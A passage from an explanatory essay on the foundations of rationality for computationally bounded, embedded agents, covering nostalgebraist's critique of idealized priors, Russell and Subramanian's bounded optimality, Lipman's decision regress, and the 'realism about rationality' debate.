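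Putnam's argument rules out a universal method. Gödel's limit rules out a perfect Bayesian who is also a computer, and the self-measurement results rule out one who knows everything about a world that contains her. Only the self-measurement results depend on the agent being inside the world she studies. The others would also apply to a computer that observed the world from outside. The dualistic agent of Bayesian theory avoids those other limits because theorists allow it to be uncomputable, which matters for any comparison between its foundations and those of a situated agent.

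A computable agent can still be a Bayesian about what she observes. The table for Laplace's formula gives an example, since the formula comes from conditioning on a computable prior. Simon Huttegger, Sean Walsh and Francesca Zaffora Blando have studied how such agents learn, in work that includes *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2026). Classical theorems show that a Bayesian assigns probability 1 to her credences converging to the truth, but do not identify the sequences of evidence on which they converge. The three identify these sequences using *algorithmic randomness*. Roughly, a sequence is random relative to a prior if it passes every computable statistical test that, according to the prior, sequences pass with probability 1. For suitable classes of questions, the agent's credences converge to the truth on every such sequence, and in some cases a computer can also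 calculate how fast they converge.

Putnam's sequence is not random in this sense. The agent gives its first n bits a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ, and since a program can generate those bits, a computable test can single the sequence out. She can therefore succeed on random sequences and still fail on Putnam's. She was certain from the start that his sequence would not occur, but that certainty does not help her if it does. Dawid made the same complaint about an agent who is certain that she will be calibrated.

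## Can an ideal theory guide an agent with limited resources?

No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, and the known algorithm for logical induction is computable but far too slow to use. Defenders of such ideals often reply that real agents can approximate them. In November 2018, a few days after *Embedded World-Models* appeared, a pseudonymous reader, nostalgebraist, rejected this reply in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* The essay argues that theories of this type offer almost no guidance to an agent that somebody could build. If that is right, it is a mistake to ask for a similar theory for agents inside the world.

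### Searching every practical strategy

According to nostalgebraist, theorists usually arrive at these ideals in the same way. They start with a class S of practical strategies, which real agents could carry out. An agent's observations give her some information about which of these strategies are good, so the theorists define a rule R that follows whichever strategy in S looks best given the observations so far. Often R instead takes an average of the strategies, weighted by past performance. Either way, R can compete with the best strategy in S because it has access to all of them.

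But R is usually not in S. For the Solomonoff prior, S contains everything a computer can do, and no computer can carry out R. For logical induction, S contains strategies that run in polynomial time, and R takes longer than polynomial time. Theorists accept this because they are describing ideal behaviour. nostalgebraist thinks ordinary Bayesianism with logical omniscience also fits this pattern, though less neatly.

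Suppose the traffic forecaster has five models of the traffic and is deciding whether to average them, with more weight on the simpler ones. The Solomonoff prior does not settle this question, even though it is itself an average that favours short programs. The prior includes both a program that averages the five models and one that uses only the third, and the evidence determines which gains weight. Any benefit the forecaster could get from averaging on her own computer is therefore available to some program in S. The ideal describes only the extra benefit of averaging in a way that no computer can.

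For the same reason, nostalgebraist denies that good practical methods approximate the ideal. A strong chess player will often make the same moves as someone who consults every possible chess player and weights their advice by past results. But she is not consulting anyone, even approximately. The moves are similar because the weighting favors good players and she is one of them.

In a later exchange he compared such ideals to a joke theory of rationality, "do the most rational thing, and also, remember to stay hydrated". Most rational behaviour conforms to this theory, and drinking water is usually a good idea, but the theory fits rational behaviour only because of its first half. He also doubted that the ideals had produced many practical methods. People preferred simple explanations long before Solomonoff, and as he put it, "We didn't get neural networks from Bayesian first principles."

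As he notes, a theory of this kind can still have practical implications if S is small enough that some feasible procedure lies outside it. The forecaster's five models form such a class, because she can run their average, which is not one of the five. If she weights them equally and conditions, the bound on mixtures described earlier ensures that her total surprise exceeds the best model's by at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. She can follow this advice, and it comes from the same inequality that makes the Solomonoff prior attractive.

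She cannot claim that she is doing as well as she possibly could, since a sixth model might beat all five. On an ordinary computer, any search she can run leaves out something else she could have done, as Putnam showed for prediction. A theory of this type can therefore either cover everything she could do or give her a search she can carry out, but not both.

### Can part of an ideal be useful?

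In the comments on MIRI's essay, a reader replied to nostalgebraist with chess as a counterexample. Minimax search examines every line of play to the end of the game and assumes that each side always makes its best move. It plays perfectly, but no computer could finish the search. But if we stop the search after a few moves and use a simple formula to judge the positions, we get a decent chess program. In this case, an impractical ideal seems to have led directly to a practical method.

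nostalgebraist answered that we can describe the same optimum in many ways, and each description gives a different series of approximations. He used the number π as an illustration. Here are two series that both converge to it:

- 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + …
- 3 + 4/(2 × 3 × 4) − 4/(4 × 5 × 6) + 4/(6 × 7 × 8) − …

After ten terms, the first series gives 3.0418 and the second gives 3.1418, while π is 3.1416 to four places. Both results are shortened versions of π, so the explanation for why the second is much closer has to come from facts about the two series.

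The same is true in chess. Another reader suggested considering only three or four moves in each position and looking four or five steps ahead. Four moves and five steps give 1,024 lines of play, compared with more than 50 million if we examine all the legal moves, about 35 in a typical position. But someone has to choose which four moves to consider, and minimax provides no way to do this. The reader proposed learning it from experience.

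This is a good answer to the claim that a method works because it is close to an ideal, but it doesn't show that the ideal was useless. Programmers learned from minimax what a search tree was for and where they could cut it, and without minimax they would have had no search to shorten. An ideal seems to help in this way when it has parts that are useful on their own, as a minimax search does. "Consult every possible strategy" has fewer such parts, though a mixture of five models is one.

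Demski and Garrabrant could have given a different defence, because they want to understand something that also occurs in practical systems and never meant anybody to run the model. A reader made a related point about Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces some data. No program can calculate it in general, but people still compress files every day, and the theory explains what compression can and can't do.

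nostalgebraist accepted that impractical theories can be valuable. He said he was criticizing one type of theory for lacking one type of value, which people sometimes expect it to have. But his objection also affects the theorist who wants only understanding. If the Solomonoff prior can't explain why one program predicts better than another, it leaves out much of what we would want to understand about prediction. MIRI partly agree, since they say that the features that make a model impractical can also make it too unlike the thing they want to study. Both sides think that AIXI defines rationality by rising above the agents it judges. They disagree about whether another theory could avoid this and still resemble Bayesianism.

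### Agents as powerful as the theory

One such theory may already exist. A reader pointed to AIXI-like agents with a reflective oracle, which can compute both an average of all the strategies open to machines like themselves and the best response to that average. In this case R belongs to S, which is unusual according to the original argument.

nostalgebraist had seen the papers on reflective oracles but had thought of them as being only about game theory. He agreed that they were relevant, and distinguished two things that "a theory of rationality for embedded agents" could mean:

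- a theory with consequences for agents as powerful as the theory itself
- a theory with consequences for agents of any power, however low

Reflective AIXI is a theory of the first kind. It explains why an agent with a reflective oracle is well designed, but it can't explain why a real robot is or isn't.

He also complained that Demski and Garrabrant had not made clear which kind they wanted. They write in their essay that "Embedded agents are non-Bayesian" and need updates that use limited resources. Yet reflective AIXI is part of its world and is a Bayesian with unlimited computing power. The complaint is fair, although MIRI list unlimited processing power among the limitations of reflective oracles, which suggests they hoped for the second kind. Work on the first kind continues, for example in Wyeth's (2025) *Unbounded Embedded Agency*.

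The boundedly rational inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues fall somewhere between the two. The construction works for any time limit on the hypotheses, so the theory applies to slow agents as well as fast ones. But it guarantees results only in the long run, so it fails nostalgebraist's test. We can't use it to judge whether a robot that will operate for an hour is well designed.

### The best program for a given machine

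Orseau and Ring complained in 2012 that earlier theories of universal intelligence ignored the constraints of the real world. They wanted "an equation of practical intelligence" with a solution that a computer could run. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had proposed a standard of this kind in 1995. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, they look for the best program rather than the best action.

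They explain the difference with a chess computer in a tournament. A program that searches until it finds the perfect move may need 10⁵⁰ times longer than the rules allow, so it loses on time. No program can make the perfect move in every position before the clock runs out. But only finitely many programs fit into the computer's memory, so at least one must have the best expected results. An agent that runs such a program is *bounded-optimal*.

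Let M be a machine and let l stand for any program it can run. If a designer gives each possible environment E a probability p(E), the value of a program is

V(l) = Σ p(E) × (utility of what happens when M runs l in E)

A bounded-optimal program l is one with the highest value V(l). The utilities reflect how long the program takes, because the world keeps changing while the machine calculates.

Russell and Subramanian give an example with three methods of choosing an action. The first takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, the second takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. The machine runs one or more of them in order. At the deadline, it takes the action chosen by the best method it has finished, and earns nothing if it has finished none.

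| Program | Deadline at exactly 6 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First method only | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Second method only | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Third method only | 0 | 0.21 |
| First method, then second | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With a deadline at exactly 6 seconds, the second method alone is best. With the uncertain deadline, it does no better than running the first method and then the second. In that sequence, the second method finishes at 7 seconds, so the machine earns 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and 0.5 if it falls later, for an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. On a machine twice as fast, the third method would take 3.5 seconds and be the best choice for the 6-second deadline. The best program therefore depends on the machine as well as the world.

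They also give efficient procedures for finding the best sequence under several kinds of deadline. In a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each address before the next letter arrives, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network at six letters a minute, with no additional computing power. These results are narrow, but they provide the theory nostalgebraist found missing, one that explains why one practical program is better than another.

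Russell and Subramanian weaken the standard so that it depends less on details of the machine. A program is *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as any rival on the original machine once the problems are complex enough. In the simple setting of the example, one program can do this for every pattern of deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. If the deadline is t seconds, the first of these limits that is at least t is less than 2t. All the programs up to and including that one take less than 4t seconds in total, so a machine four times as fast finishes them in time. This guarantee resembles those of Oesterheld and colleagues, since the program needs more computing power than the rivals it matches.

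### Who decides which program is best?

Russell and Subramanian say that the utility function is external to the agent and its environment, and defines the problem the designer must solve. The probabilities over environments also belong to the designer. Bounded optimality therefore depends on an outside designer, as Orseau and Ring's measure does.

If the designer is another agent in the world, such as an engineer, she has limited resources too. The computer scientist Sanmay Das favours bounded optimality as a goal, but raises two difficulties with it. It isn't obvious which problems the designer should expect the agent to face, and even if she knew, finding the best program would usually be intractable. In Russell and Subramanian's chess example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory could hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Das concludes that a designer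 typically won't be able to produce a provably bounded-optimal agent.

A further difficulty for a theory of belief is that Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by what it does and leave open whether it thinks at all. The best program for a given machine may contain nothing that we could call a credence. If it does have credences, they may be incoherent, because making them coherent would take time that the program can better use elsewhere. We can use bounded optimality to judge when an agent's way of forming beliefs serves it well, but we would need further theorems to learn what those beliefs are like.

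### Deciding how to decide

An agent could try to judge for herself, without the designer, how much thinking is worthwhile. In 1967 Savage asked whether his theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximize expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. But working out the best way to deliberate also takes effort, often more than making the original decision.

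*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) gives an example in which an agent can take $100 or choose an option that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. Suppose the agent's credence that the number is prime is one half, so both choices have an expected value of $100. If he could find out for free, he would expect to get $150, because he would take the $100 if the number was prime and the $200 if it wasn't. Finding out is therefore worth up to $50 to him.

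But he may not know what the calculation would cost. If he thinks the cost is equally likely to be $10 or $100, he expects it to be $55 and should not start. Then he notices a $5 book from which he could learn the cost. There is an even chance that it is $10, in which case he does the calculation and gains $40, so the book has an expected value of $20 and he should buy it. He may also be unsure whether he would understand the book, and there may be some way of finding that out. Each way of resolving his uncertainty is another option he may be uncertain about.

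Lipman asks whether this process has an end. He starts with the actions an agent can take and the agent's uncertainty about them. Then he adds every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, the uncertainty about those procedures, every procedure for reducing that, and so on. He wants a *fixed point*, a set of options that already includes every way of resolving uncertainty about those options.

Going through all the finite levels is not always enough, because a procedure could use one calculation from every finite level in turn. Such a procedure doesn't belong to any finite level, so it has to be added afterwards, along with the uncertainty about it. Lipman therefore continues the sequence using transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to count past infinity. He proves that the sequence always reaches a fixed point, as long as there is a limit on how much any one calculation can reveal.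 Without such a limit, there would always be more possible calculations than the model had states to describe them.

At the fixed point, no question remains about how to decide, and the agent takes the option that looks best. Lipman stresses that the theorist goes through the infinite sequence, not the agent. His result therefore shows that economists can consistently describe an agent with limited rationality as choosing the best procedure, but it does not give the agent a way to find that procedure.

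"Best" also means something weaker for Lipman than for Russell and Subramanian. Lipman's agent chooses what he perceives to be best, and his perceptions may be completely wrong. Lipman follows Hacking in letting the agent treat logically impossible states as possible until he has ruled them out, so a very confused agent can meet the standard without correcting his mistakes. Such an agent can fail Russell and Subramanian's standard, but he may be unable to tell whether he meets it.

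In practice the regress ends because people and machines do some things without first deciding to do them. A computer, for example, does not choose to execute its program. This is a good reason to evaluate whole programs instead of single decisions, as Russell and Subramanian do, but the evaluator is then again someone other than the agent.

### More like momentum or more like fitness?

A doubt about whether rationality has a simple theory underlies these disagreements. In September 2018 Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for a mindset he was sceptical of. A wiki page on the dispute, *Something like realism about rationality*, quotes his description of it as one "in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists have exact equations for momentum, but nobody can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms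 of its other traits, even though fitness is central to biology. Ngo connected his scepticism about this mindset with his scepticism about research like Demski and Garrabrant's.

He later restated the disagreement as one over how much we can learn about the AI systems people are worried about from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence. This version is close to nostalgebraist's question about ideals and practical agents.

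Demski thought rationality was more plausibly like fitness than like momentum, and that this was good enough for his research. Biologists have mathematical theories of fitness, although their models simplify a great deal, for instance by assuming that generations never overlap. He thought a more revealing contrast would have been between momentum and the bystander effect, the finding in social psychology that people are less likely to help when others are present. Someone who thought rationality was like the bystander effect would have much better reason to doubt that a general mathematical theory was worth looking for.

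The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that the difference between momentum and fitness does matter if we want to build things. According to the wiki's summary, he starts from the premise that imprecise theories are very hard to use for building things two or more levels of abstraction above them. Engineers can use several layers of theory built on mechanics because the errors stay small at each layer. If a theory of rationality is only roughly right, the errors may be too large by the time anyone applies it to a particular system. Shah compared this to studying antidepressants. What makes animals fit is a fascinating question, but someone who wants to know how the drugs work will do better to observe an animal that has taken one.

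This argument is stronger against using a theory to design AI systems than against the theory itself. Bayesianism does not predict how any particular person will reason either, and its defenders do not usually count this against its foundations. Bounded optimality also suggests that both sides could be partly right, because its definition is short but Russell and Subramanian expect the programs that satisfy it to be "rather arcane". They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who discussed how a philosophy department should choose its doctoral students and concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating.

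In a later comment on Alex_Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, Ngo wrote that he now basically endorses something very close to the view he had criticized, and that we should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. Demski's position did not depend on Ngo's original contrast, so Ngo's change of mind does not settle their disagreement about which kind of theory to expect.

### Ideal norms for non-ideal thinkers

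Philosophers have recently debated whether norms that only an ideal thinker could meet can have any authority over ordinary people. Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that they can, because we may get some of the benefits of coherence by coming closer to it.

In the earlier rain example, the person with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would benefit from moving only halfway to 0.5 and 0.5. At 0.55 and 0.55, her Brier penalty falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whether or not it rains. Moving instead to 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain would make her fully coherent but raise her penalty to 1.62 if it stays dry.

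This answers part of nostalgebraist's objection to talk of approximation, because it shows what the person gains at each step and why. It works less well when she can't tell which changes would make her beliefs more coherent. To be more coherent about the digit of pi, the traffic forecaster would have to move toward certainty that it is 7, and finding that out would take the calculation she hasn't done.

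Jennifer Carr defends the study of ideals in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022). She distinguishes ideal epistemology, which ignores human limitations in order to study pure epistemic rationality, from non-ideal epistemology, which looks for norms that most people can satisfy most of the time. She bases her defence on what we mean when we evaluate beliefs and why we evaluate them. If the two kinds of evaluation have different purposes, a believer can fall short of the ideal without violating the standards that apply to people. But on this defence, the ideal no longer directly guides a limited thinker.

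Carr also objected to theories of bounded rationality, arguing among other things that they depend too much on context. David Thorstad replied in *Why Bounded Rationality (in Epistemology)?*, which draws on how cognitive scientists study limited thinkers. In *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), he shifts attention from the beliefs people end up with to the inquiries that produce them. On such a view, a forecaster who has ten seconds to price tickets on a remote digit of pi can be right to stop at 10 cents for each, and the incoherence of her prices doesn't show that she used the time badly.
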